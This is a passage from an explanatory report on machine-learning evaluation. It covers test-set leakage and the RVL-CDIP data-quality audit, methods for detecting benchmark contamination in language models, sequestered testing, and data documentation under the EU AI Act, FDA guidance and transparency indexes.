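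Repeated tuning against one test set affects the sampling difference, E − M. Suppose 100 candidate models all have a true accuracy of 90%, and a developer scores each on the same 1,000 cases. If their scores vary independently, the best will score about 92.4% by luck. Real candidates share many mistakes, which reduces the effect of luck, but developers can also deliberately tune to the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses the word "benchmaxxing" for writing training examples that resemble a test, or guessing what its scoring rewards, without using the test cases.

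### How much copies add to a score

If a share *d* of the test cases have copies in the training data, the score is

*d* × (accuracy on copied cases) + (1 − *d*) × (accuracy on fresh cases).

Suppose 35.2% of cases have near-copies in training, and the model is right on 99% of those and 90% of the fresh ones. Its score is

0.352 × 99% + 0.648 × 90% = 93.2%.

The model fails on 10% of fresh cases but appears to fail on 6.8%, so leakage makes its failure rate look about a third lower than it is. Leakage also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. If a model passes all 3,000 test cases but 35.2% of them have near-copies in training, only 1,944 are fresh. Those support a claim of at most 1 failure in 648 fresh cases, instead of 1 in 1,000.

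Familiar cases inflate the score only if they are more common in the test than in use. An office that receives the same order forms every week will keep giving the system near-copies of pages it was trained on. If 20% of the office's documents were near-copies, the score would be too high by (0.352 − 0.2) × 9 = 1.4 points, compared with 3.2 points if none were.

### The audit of RVL-CDIP

The 35.2% figure comes from RVL-CDIP, a benchmark for sorting scanned pages into 16 types, such as letters, invoices and résumés. Its 400,000 pages come from litigation against American tobacco companies. The standard split has 320,000 pages for training and 40,000 each for validation and testing, and the best reported accuracy is 98.8%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, October 2026) examined the quality of the data behind such scores.

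The researchers first had software pick out the ten most similar training pages for each test page, then compared the images and text of each pair. Two scans of the same page counted as copies. So did two completed versions of the same form, because a page's layout largely determines its type. At least 35.2% of the test pages had a copy in the training data, ranging from 2% of file folders to 82% of specifications. On pairs the researchers had judged by hand, the method identified no false pairs but missed about one true pair in six.

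The validation pages had almost the same share of copies, 35.4%. The copies were therefore spread through the collection before the split, and a new random split would scatter them again. Preventing this requires finding the copies first, then deleting them or keeping each group of copies on one side of the split.

The second fault is that identification codes on the pages can help reveal a document's type. The parties stamped these codes on their documents during the litigation, and about 92% of the pages carry one. Documents with neighbouring numbers tend to be of the same type, and about 99.9% of the codes on handwritten pages begin with a 5. A classifier given only features of the codes, such as their position and number, was right 69% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, the accuracy of Donut, a publicly available model,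 fell from 95.2% to 84.2%.

The third fault is wrong labels. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking all 400,000 pages and found errors in about 10.5% of the labels. The rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31% for letters, many of which were really memos. A model cannot score 98.8% on these labels without reproducing most of the errors. LayoutLMv3, which reads both the text and the image of a page, repeated the original wrong label on 76% of the test pages that reviewers had reassigned to another type.

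The codes help models repeat such errors. Erasing them lowered the image models' scores by 12 to 18 points on test pages whose labels the reviewers could neither confirm nor correct, and by 2 to 4 points on the other pages.

Larson and Leach then repaired the three faults together by correcting the labels, erasing the codes from training and test pages, and scoring models only on test pages with no known copy. All 13 models they retrained scored higher than on the original benchmark, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate, rose from 94.8% to 96.5%. The errors in the old labels had lowered scores by more than the copies and codes had raised them. Part of the rise, however, comes from dropping pages that fitted no type, fitted several or remained doubtful, which made the test easier.

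### Why the corrections cannot simply be added

The table shows how each repair changed the accuracy of three models, in percentage points. BERT uses only the text of a page, and AlexNet uses only its image.

| Repair | LayoutLMv3 | BERT | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels corrected, model retrained | +2.7 | +3.3 | +3.5 |
| Codes erased, model retrained | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Copied test pages left out | −1.8 | −3.0 | −3.5 |
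| Sum of the three (from unrounded figures) | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| All three repairs together | +1.7 | +1.1 | +0.9 |

BERT gains 1.1 points, although the separate corrections add up to a loss of 0.6. For each of the 13 models, the sum is 1.2 to 1.8 points too low.

The effects of these faults cannot simply be added together, mainly because the faults overlap. Wrong or doubtful labels are more common among test pages without a copy in the training data (13.1%) than among pages with one (9.4%), so removing the copied pages raises the share of bad labels in the test. For LayoutLMv3, removing them lowers accuracy by 1.8 points with the old labels but only 0.9 points with the corrected ones. The other 0.9 points are due to bad labels, and a simple sum subtracts them even though correcting the labels has already accounted for them. The codes also overlap with the labels, because models use the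 codes mainly to reproduce labels that the page itself does not support.

These three corrections can't be added together like the terms of the gap equation, because they all start from the original benchmark, while each term in the equation starts from the rate at which the previous one ended.

With corrected labels, leaving out the copies lowered the 13 models' scores by between 0.9 and 3.1 points. A simple classifier based on word counts fell the most. Its published scores imply an accuracy of about 99% on copied pages and 90% on the rest, almost exactly the figures in the example above.

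To check whether the copied pages were just easier, Larson and Leach also tested models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP. With the original labels, leaving out the copies changed the scores of six of these models by between −0.6 and +1.4 points, which suggests that memorization explains most of the drop in the trained models' scores. The control is not perfect, because the scores of four large language models changed by between −2.6 and +0.3 points.

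Even with corrected labels, the test score poorly predicts accuracy on other documents. On 1,002 mostly newer pages from other sources, image models trained on the original labels scored 22 to 28 points lower than on the original test. Correcting the labels narrowed the gap to between 9 and 20 points. RVL-CDIP supplies no text, so anyone using a text model must also choose software to read the scans. Changing that software moved the text models' accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points.

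### Looking for leakage in language models

Developers who have the training data can search it for test questions. *FlexiSLM* (2026), which presents a model for spoken questions and answers, reports exact matches for 20% of one test set and 36% of another, and gives scores with and without the matching questions. The matches are mostly short factual questions, which could have come from other quiz collections. The amount of overlap found depends on what counts as a match. In a data set of sentence pairs, *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) found that 27% of test sentences also appeared in the training data, but only 0.042% of complete test items did.

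A search for shared wording misses reworded questions. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training examples that pose the same task as a test question, or supply its key idea, in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. They also fine-tuned models on data in which 4 examples in 10,000 were reworded questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on other MuSR questions, whose duplicates the models had not been trained on. Removing the duplicates of particular questions would therefore not remove all of the benefit.

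A second method is to look for test material in a model's output. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, researchers gave four models a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and its reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, including a spelling mistake in one task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

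When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and ERNIE dropped from first to last of the four models. The drop is strong evidence of leakage, but the lower score is not an estimate of ERNIE's ability, because the model might have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, the penalty cut its score from 98.6% to 14.2%. Only 14.6% of the questions had not been flagged as leaked, so the model got about 97% of those right. It may be good at such questions, or it may have seen those in training too without reciting them.

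Another version of the method gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether the model completes it. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) tested seven models this way on recent mathematics contest problems, most of which could not have been in their training data. Given up to 60% of each problem, no model completed any of them word for word. Given 80%, the models did so in 8.6% of cases, often because only a stock ending such as "Find m+n" remained. The test can also miss leakage, since models fine-tuned from a base model that other researchers had heavily flagged for it showed almost no recall.

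The third method compares old questions with new equivalents. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the changed ones. Its score may have dropped because it had seen the originals, because its developers had trained it on similar tasks, or because the changed tasks are harder. Testing a model that cannot have seen the originals helps separate these explanations. If that model scored 5 points lower on the changed tasks, their difficulty could account for about 5 points of Kimi's 16-point drop, and only the other 11 would need another explanation.

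### What is a clean result worth?

Outsiders cannot search secret training data, and even developers may know only part of what their model was trained on. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports no exact match between one of its test sets and the developers' own training data, but the developers could not rule out paraphrases or overlap with the pretraining data of the models they started from.

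The remaining option is to test a model's behaviour. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) ask a model to predict words in a text, with and without showing it related passages. These passages tend to help the model predict unfamiliar text but interfere with its predictions of memorised text. On 11 open models with known training data, the method ranked a seen collection above an unseen one about 95% of the time. The researchers call their results on closed commercial models mainly exploratory. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that no method it tested could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a model had trained on, and that the signals became less stable for industry models.

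A clean result is therefore worth only as much as the test's chance of catching leakage. Suppose an assessor thinks leakage is as likely as not, and uses a test that catches it 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability of leakage is still

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 41%.

If the test caught 95% of leaks, a clean result would lower the probability of leakage to about 5%. Nobody knows what share of leaks the test catches in a closed model, so a clean result cannot support a claim that there was no leakage.

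### Keeping the test separate

When data fall into natural groups, developers can assign whole groups, rather than individual records, to the training or test set. All the X-rays of a patient, all the frames from a drive and all the completed versions of a form then stay in the same set, as the pedestrian figures did in SMIRK. The right grouping depends on the claim. Splitting by patient still leaves images from the same hospital's machines in both sets, so a claim about new hospitals also needs external validation.

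The publisher of a benchmark can also put a marker, a long random string of characters, in every file. Model developers can then filter out any page that contains it. Outsiders can test whether a finished model can complete the string, which it could hardly do unless the string was in its training data. But this protection works only if developers cooperate, and it fails when someone reposts the questions without the string.

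Questions written after a model's training cutoff cannot be in its training data, but older versions of them can. Anand notes that other researchers found that problems similar to several in a 2025 mathematics contest were online before the contest. A new test also soon loses its advantage, because the next model may train on it once it is public.

A *sequestered* test avoids this by keeping the cases secret and bringing the models to them. NIST (2026) announced a programme of this kind in July, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations can submit data that nobody else has access to, along with a task, and developers can volunteer their models. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests:

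- 641 trials on measurements of quantum dots, tiny structures that confine single electrons;
- 10,000 trials on images of human genome data;
- 3,000 trials on recognising public safety events in images.

The programme started with results from a single example model. NIST plans to publish each model's scores with their margins of error. Its *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

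Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent every kind of leakage. A developer who can submit many versions of a model and see each score can still tune to the test. If the model runs on its owner's computers, the owner also receives the questions, and the test stays secret only if the owner doesn't keep them.

Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the reference answers. The faults in RVL-CDIP were found because anyone could examine its pages. If 3% of the reference answers in a hidden test of 10,000 cases were wrong, no outsider could identify any of the 300 errors. The organisers could let independent reviewers see the cases in confidence, but readers would then have to trust the reviewers.

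They could instead publish a random sample of the cases, which would then no longer be secret. If about 300 published cases from the genome test contained no errors, that would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the test's reference answers are wrong. The quantum-dot test would need about 220 cases, a third of its total.

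## What data documentation records and who requires it

A buyer who cannot examine a secret test set has to rely on a written description of it. The same is true of most other data, because a hospital won't hand over its patients' X-rays and nobody can read the hundreds of millions of documents used to train a language model. Good documentation lets an outsider judge the terms of the gap equation without seeing the data. European law will soon require it for some systems, and the American regulator of medical devices recommends it, but most developers of large language models publish very little.

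### A specimen record

The table below is a short record for an imaginary collection of chest X-rays. The developer wants a model that warns doctors in American emergency departments when an adult's X-ray shows a collapsed lung.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Training: hospitals A and B. Test: hospitals C, D and E, in three different states |
| Dates | Training: 2019–2023. Test: 2024 |
| Selection | Test images drawn at random, plus extra ones whose hospital report mentioned a collapsed lung. This raises the share with a collapsed lung from 2% to 10% |
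| Reference answers, training | Software extracted them from hospital reports. A check of 500 found 20 wrong |
| Reference answers, test | Two radiologists read each image separately, without the hospital report, and each found 400 collapsed lungs. They disagreed on 240 of 4,000 images, and a third radiologist decided those |
| Cleaning | Training: 1,100 duplicates removed. Test: 160 unreadable images removed |
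| Division | 48,000 images for training and tuning, 4,000 for testing. No patient is in both sets, and each test patient has one image |
| Slices | Of the 400 test images with a collapsed lung, 340 come from fixed machines and 60 from portable ones |
| Known gaps | Nobody under 18. No record of which patients already had a chest drain |
| Versions | 1.0, March 2025. 1.1, June 2025: 22 reference answers in the test set corrected |

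The selection entry changes how a reader should interpret the results. Suppose the model catches 90% of collapsed lungs and raises a false alarm on 5% of images without one. On the test, two thirds of its alerts will be correct, but in an emergency department, where collapsed lungs are a fifth as common, only about 27% will be. A doctor had already noticed the collapsed lung in every extra image, so the test may also contain too few of the subtle cases that doctors overlook.

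Disagreement between labellers needs more than one percentage. The two radiologists agreed on 94% of the images, but most images are plainly normal. At least one of them saw a collapsed lung in 520 images, and they agreed on only 280 of those, or 54%. Two people who each marked a random tenth of the images would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1:

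(0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67.

The third radiologist found a collapsed lung in 120 of the 240 disputed images, bringing the final total of positive images to 400. So for 30% of the positive reference answers, one of the three radiologists disagreed. If the data set marks those images, a tester can check whether most of the model's misses are images the radiologists disagreed on.

Removing duplicates from the training images does no harm. If the finished product doesn't reject unreadable images, removing them from the test set is a problem, because the score then leaves out nearly 4% of the images the model will receive. The slice counts show that the test can prove little about portable machines. Even if the model found all 60 of those collapsed lungs, it could still miss almost 5% of such cases in use.

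The missing information about chest drains matters because doctors use these tubes to treat collapsed lungs. A model could score well by recognising the tube, then fail on untreated patients, who need the warning most. The version history shows when the test's answers changed. Correcting 22 of 4,000 answers can move a model's accuracy by up to 0.55 percentage points, so a rise from 95.0% on version 1.0 to 95.4% on version 1.1 may not mean the model improved.

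### From datasheets to machine-readable records

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every data set should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The datasheet lists questions about why people made the data set, what is in it, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. At about the same time, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a companion for finished models called a model card, a one- or two-page document on a model's intended use and its results for different groups of people.

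Both are documents for people to read and are hard to search or compare in bulk. Newer formats store the same kind of information in fields that software can process. MLCommons, an industry and university consortium, released one called Croissant in 2024. It describes a data set's files, their contents and their division into training and test sets, and an extension covers collection, labelling and known biases. SPDX, a format that companies use to list the components of their software, now has fields for data sets. A program can then flag a blank field or detect that a model used version 1.0 of a data set when the test report refers to version 1.1, but it cannot check whether a completed field is true.

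### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its most detailed duties on *high-risk* systems, which include software that screens job applicants and many medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the legal text on their data, as amended in July 2026. Paragraph 2 requires developers to manage their training, validation and testing data in a way that suits the system's intended purpose. It names eight matters in particular:

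- design choices;
- how people collected the data and where the data came from;
- preparation, including labelling and cleaning;
- assumptions about what the data measure and represent;
- whether the available data are sufficient and suitable;
- possible biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination;
- measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases;
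- gaps that stand in the way of compliance, and how to deal with them.

Most rows of the specimen have a counterpart in this list, but the list has no item on disagreement between labellers, keeping the test set away from developers, or versions.

Paragraph 3 requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors, all judged against the intended purpose. *Recital 67*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies these criteria to labels as well. The Commission's plain-language summary leaves out the qualifications and calls for data that are representative and free of errors. That summary is not binding, and no developer could comply with it literally. For example, radiologists who disagree on 6% of images cannot produce reference answers that everyone would accept as free of errors.

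On a natural reading, the best-effort wording applies only to errors and completeness. A developer could therefore defend some wrong labels by showing that removing them was not feasible, but could not defend irrelevant data that way. The Act gives no numbers for any of these criteria, so it doesn't settle whether 4% of training answers may be wrong or whether 60 images from portable machines are enough.

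The reference to intended purpose can make a developer's task easier or harder. A company that sells its X-ray software only for adults does not need images of children. But paragraph 4 requires the data to reflect the geographical, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. If the company sold the software in Spain, it would have to consider whether patients, machines and medical practice in five American hospitals are similar enough to those in Spain. Paragraph 3 lets a developer meet the criteria with a combination of data sets, so adding Spanish images could be a solution. For systems built without training, such as those that use hand-written rules, Article 10 applies only to the test data.

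Article 10 is about handling data well, and other parts of the Act require documentation. Under Article 11, a developer must prepare a technical file before selling the system and keep the file up to date. Annex IV requires the file to include, where relevant, datasheets on the training data that describe their origin, scope and main characteristics, how the developer obtained and selected them, and the procedures for labelling and cleaning them. The file must also cover the validation and test data, the measures of accuracy, and the test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign. Article 18 requires the developer to keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market. The file is for regulators and official assessors, while customers get only the instructions for use, which under Article 13 include information about the data "when appropriate".

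These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. They were due to begin in August 2026 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The amendment did not change the quality criteria in paragraph 3.

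### The unfinished data standard

A European standard may eventually supply some of the detail that Article 10 leaves out. Once the EU has published a *harmonised* standard's reference in its Official Journal, developers who follow the standard get a legal presumption that their system meets the corresponding requirements, according to the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The one for data, prEN 18284, is a draft. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*, it will define measures and methods for assessing whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. These are close to the four properties in AMLAS, with representativeness in place of balance.

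Work on the draft began in September 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the German standards body DIN. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the committee reviewed the draft at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry in which national standards bodies vote and comment. In July, the Luxembourg data sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026) still listed it as under development.

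The European standards organisations have shortened the remaining steps. If the enquiry goes well, they will skip the usual final vote and deal with the comments in the next version, according to CEN and CENELEC (2025). Even a bad result might not cause a long delay, judging by EN 18286, a companion standard on quality management. Its draft failed to win enough votes in an enquiry that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, as ETUC reports. Luxembourg's July list nevertheless includes it among the published standards, so it took at most about nine months from the start of its enquiry. At that pace, prEN 18284 could be ready before December 2027 even if its enquiry began in early 2027.

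Developers who want guidance sooner can use the international ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning or a European technical report from 2024. iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* says the report includes quality measures, a data life cycle and the properties data need for unbiased testing. However, a technical report is advisory, and following it does not bring the legal presumption.

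### What the FDA asks of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published in January 2025, recommends what to include in an application for a device that uses AI. The draft is much more specific than Article 10 but has less force, because "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation.

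| Subject | Article 10 | FDA draft |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | How people collected the data, and their origin | Named clinical sites, dates, criteria for including patients, size and limitations of each data set |
| Reference answers | Labelling practices that suit the purpose | How experts reached them, their number and qualifications, how much they varied, and what happened to doubtful cases |
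| Independence of test data | No explicit rule | Developers have no access to the test data, which in general come from different sites |
| Representativeness | "Sufficiently representative" for the purpose | Figures for disease severity, age, sex, race, equipment and sites, with results by subgroup |

The word "validation" has different meanings in European and American files. The EU AI Act uses "validation data" to mean data for tuning a model. The FDA calls those "tuning" data and uses "validation" for checks on the finished device, including the final test.

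The FDA goes furthest beyond Article 10 in its questions about the reference answer, which it calls the reference standard. It wants a description of the uncertainty in that standard and an assessment of whether the variation between clinicians is normal for that kind of measurement. It also recommends that labellers work without seeing each other's decisions. Otherwise, the second radiologist in the specimen might go along with the first, and the high agreement on record would not reflect independent judgments.

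The advice on independence is meant to expose misleading clues, such as a ruler in every photograph of a skin cancer, because test data from other hospitals may not contain them. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate for the final test, and hospitals C, D and E in the specimen would meet that standard. It also asks companies to list any differences between the version they tested and the version they release, so it can check that nobody has adjusted the model "opportunistically in light of the test data".

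Test data should go through only the processing that real inputs will get. Under this advice, the developer in the specimen would have to put the 160 unreadable images back or show that the product itself rejects such images. If patient information is missing, the company should explain why and justify using the data without it. If data come from abroad, the company should explain how patients and medical practice there compare with those in the United States, and the agency may want a larger share of American data for AI than for other devices.

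The guidance was still a draft at the start of October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put the final version on the B-list, for documents that the agency publishes if resources permit, and it did not appear that year. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has moved it to its top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026.

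The draft also asks a company that built its device on an existing model to name the data used to develop that model. This is easy for a public image classifier but may be impossible for a commercial language model, because the developer usually keeps that information secret. In August 2026, the agency issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). It counts device makers' limited information about other companies' models among the risks, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

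### Public summaries for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, can serve many tasks; large language models are an example. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of such a model to publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the European Commission. The developer must list the main public data sets and the web domains that supplied the most material, and give information about licensed data, users' data, and text generated by other models. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

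California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (AlgeriaTech News, *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*), requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data sets, the approximate number of items, the types of labels, any cleaning, the dates of collection, and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted work. This is somewhat closer to a quality record than the European summary, but a developer could comply with both laws without revealing how many labels are wrong or how many benchmark questions are in the training data.

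Early compliance with the European duty was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found only a few published summaries and assessed five. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, which got top marks throughout, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. As of March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary that followed the template, although some companies had included a paragraph or two about training data in other documents. The Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2026, and Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that companies were taking advantage of the delay.

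The most recent broad survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), is from December 2025, before AB 2013 took effect. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Twenty of these concern how companies acquired and processed their data and what the data contain, such as the five largest sources of each kind and the mix of languages. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

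The fall is partly due to the researchers rewriting the questions in 2025 and adding companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but did not in 2025. Companies that prepared their own reports for the survey scored considerably higher, so a score depends partly on how much effort a company puts into answering. The score measures only disclosure, so a company that scored 14 could still have excellent data.

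None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores. An outsider who wants to estimate the leakage difference, S − E, for one of these models therefore has to use the behavioural tests, which are unreliable.

Companies that let anyone download their models are not always more open about data. Among them, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models rather than about training data.

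### Reasons for keeping training data secret

Developers say that their choice of data is a trade secret. A company may spend a great deal finding out which mixture of web pages, computer code and textbooks works best, and a rival could copy that mixture from a detailed record. xAI made this kind of argument when it sued California over AB 2013 at the end of 2025. The argument is reasonable for exact proportions and filtering rules. It is much weaker for the share of wrong labels, the overlap with public benchmarks or a list of known gaps, because these would be very useful to a safety assessor but of little use to a rival. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do, although IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may expect such documents before they buy.

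Lawsuits give companies another reason to say little about their data sources, though they rarely admit it. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. A precise list of sources can become evidence in the next case, and AlgeriaTech News observes that a vague disclosure "is easier to defend than a specific one". Blankvoort and colleagues likewise attribute the growing secrecy to competition and the wish to avoid liability. These motives explain the companies' behaviour, but copyright holders would hardly accept them as a justification, because they need to know whether a company used their work.

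Security is a more serious concern. A few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model, and a full list of the websites a developer collects would show attackers where to plant them. A list of the largest sources reveals much less, because attackers can already guess that developers use popular websites. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding faults. They discovered the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's training data only because its makers had published the data. For a hidden test set, a developer can publish the number of cases, their sources and the labelling method without revealing the cases.

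Data documentation describes a collection and seldom needs to mention individuals, so developers can usually publish it even when privacy is a good reason to withhold the data itself, such as X-rays or users' conversations. However, details about very small groups can identify people. If the record shows that hospital E supplied one test image of a woman over 90 with a collapsed lung in 2024, her neighbours may recognise her. Merging small groups into larger ones would protect her but hide how few such patients the test included. The developer can instead give the regulator the exact count and publish "fewer than ten", which is enough to show a hospital with many elderly patients that the test included few patients like theirs.

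## What data documentation can and cannot establish

A regulator who is told exactly how many elderly patients are in a data set must still decide whether to believe the count and what it would imply about the model. The developer may have changed the data since counting, or described a data set it never used. Even a true and complete record of the data does not, on its own, tell a buyer whether the model is safe and accurate.

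### Six claims, in order

People use data documentation to support several claims, some of which need much more evidence from outside the documentation than others. The table starts with the claim that needs the least evidence.

| Claim | What the document alone supports | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The record is unaltered | Almost nothing, since anyone can edit a file and its date | A fingerprint of the record that an outsider has held since a known date |
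| The developer used this data set | The developer's word | Repeating parts of the training, or a proof tied to the finished model |
| The developer followed the stated process | The developer's word | Logs, raw files, and confirmation from outsiders such as the hospitals |
| The data have the stated properties | A check that the numbers fit together | Fresh counts, and fresh reference answers for a random sample |
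| The model is accurate in use | Reasons to distrust a score or narrow its scope | Results on independent cases from the conditions of use |
| The model has no hidden unsafe behaviour | Hints about where to look | Targeted tests, study of the model's internals and monitoring, none of which settles the matter |

Doubt about an early claim usually weakens the later ones. If the developer trained on a different data set, for example, the listed properties may be true but irrelevant. Still, the later claims do not strictly depend on the earlier ones. A model can be accurate even if its record is false, and a developer may alter a record only to correct a spelling mistake.

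It takes little work to check whether the numbers in a record are consistent, and those in the chest X-ray record are. The two radiologists each found 400 collapsed lungs and agreed on 280, so each found 120 that the other did not, which gives the 240 disagreements in the record. This doesn't show that the numbers are real, because carefully invented numbers can be consistent too.

### Why a record can rule data out more easily than in

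Data are good enough to support a claim only if many conditions hold at once. The patients, machines and reference answers have to be right, no patient may appear in both the training and test sets, and other conditions that nobody has thought to list must also hold. One failed condition is enough to show that the data don't support the claim, but even after 19 out of 20 conditions have been confirmed, the last could still fail.

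A children's hospital can therefore reject the X-ray test after reading one line, "Nobody under 18". A hospital that treats only adults finds nothing that rules the test out, but it learns only that the developer admits to none of the disqualifying faults the form covers. Developers also rarely gain by inventing faults in their own data, so a reader can usually believe an admitted gap, but a claimed strength needs checking.

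If the documentation shows that the test data included no children, the test cannot establish whether the software works on children, though it may work perfectly well on them. Likewise, a record that some patients are in both the training and test sets makes the score suspect but does not show how much too high it is.

Random sampling is an important exception to this asymmetry. If a developer draws test cases at random from the conditions of use, the sample will tend to reflect even the factors that nobody listed. A truthful record of such a draw, together with 3,000 correct results and sound reference answers, supports a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000. Few developers can truthfully record such a draw. The X-ray test images, for example, come from three hospitals and include extra cases that doctors had already noticed.

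### Is a careful process evidence of good data?

A company that measures disagreement between its labellers and tracks versions of its data probably has better data than one that does neither, so documented procedures may deserve some weight as evidence of quality. Drug regulation works similarly. Nobody tests every pill in a batch, and regulators trust a factory partly because of its written procedures.

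That is a reasonable inference, but its strength depends on how often poor data sets also come with full records. Suppose half of all data sets are good, and that 80% of the good ones and 40% of the poor ones have full records. A full record then raises the probability that the data are good from 50% to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%.

If a law makes everyone keep records, as the EU AI Act will for high-risk systems, perhaps 100% of careful developers and 95% of careless ones would have full records. A full record would then raise the probability that a developer is careful only from 50% to 51%. A reader would have to look at what is in the record to tell careful developers from careless ones.

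A documented process is better evidence when somebody has measured how often it fails. It is more useful to know that a program for finding copies misses one true pair in six than to know only that the developer ran one. Without such a measurement, even a demanding process can prove less reliable than expected, as the review of SWE-bench Verified did. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) also doubt whether rules about procedure, without rules about outcomes, can ensure that medical AI benefits patients (*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*).

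### Missing information and recalls of medical devices

American medical devices offer a partial test of the objection, because the FDA publishes summaries of the devices it authorises and also records recalls. Of the summaries for 691 AI devices that the agency cleared between 1995 and July 2023, 53.3% did not give the size of the training sample, 46.7% did not give the study design, and 95.5% did not describe the patients' demographic characteristics. If good records go with good products, devices with less complete summaries should have more problems later, such as recalls.

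*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, August 2025) checked 950 devices against the FDA's recall database. There were 182 recalls involving 60 devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for medical specialty, period of clearance and type of company.

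*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024. It used Windecker and colleagues' data, which separate devices whose makers reported that there was no clinical study from devices whose summaries do not mention whether there was one.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
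|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Explicitly not done | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not mentioned | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Companies recalled devices in the last group 2.8 times as often as devices with a reported study. When Ren and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for other differences, the ratio of recall rates fell to 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52. The interval includes 1, the ratio that would mean no difference. They still count this as an increased risk, because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. Part of the fall comes from the method, which shrinks weak effects to avoid false discoveries.

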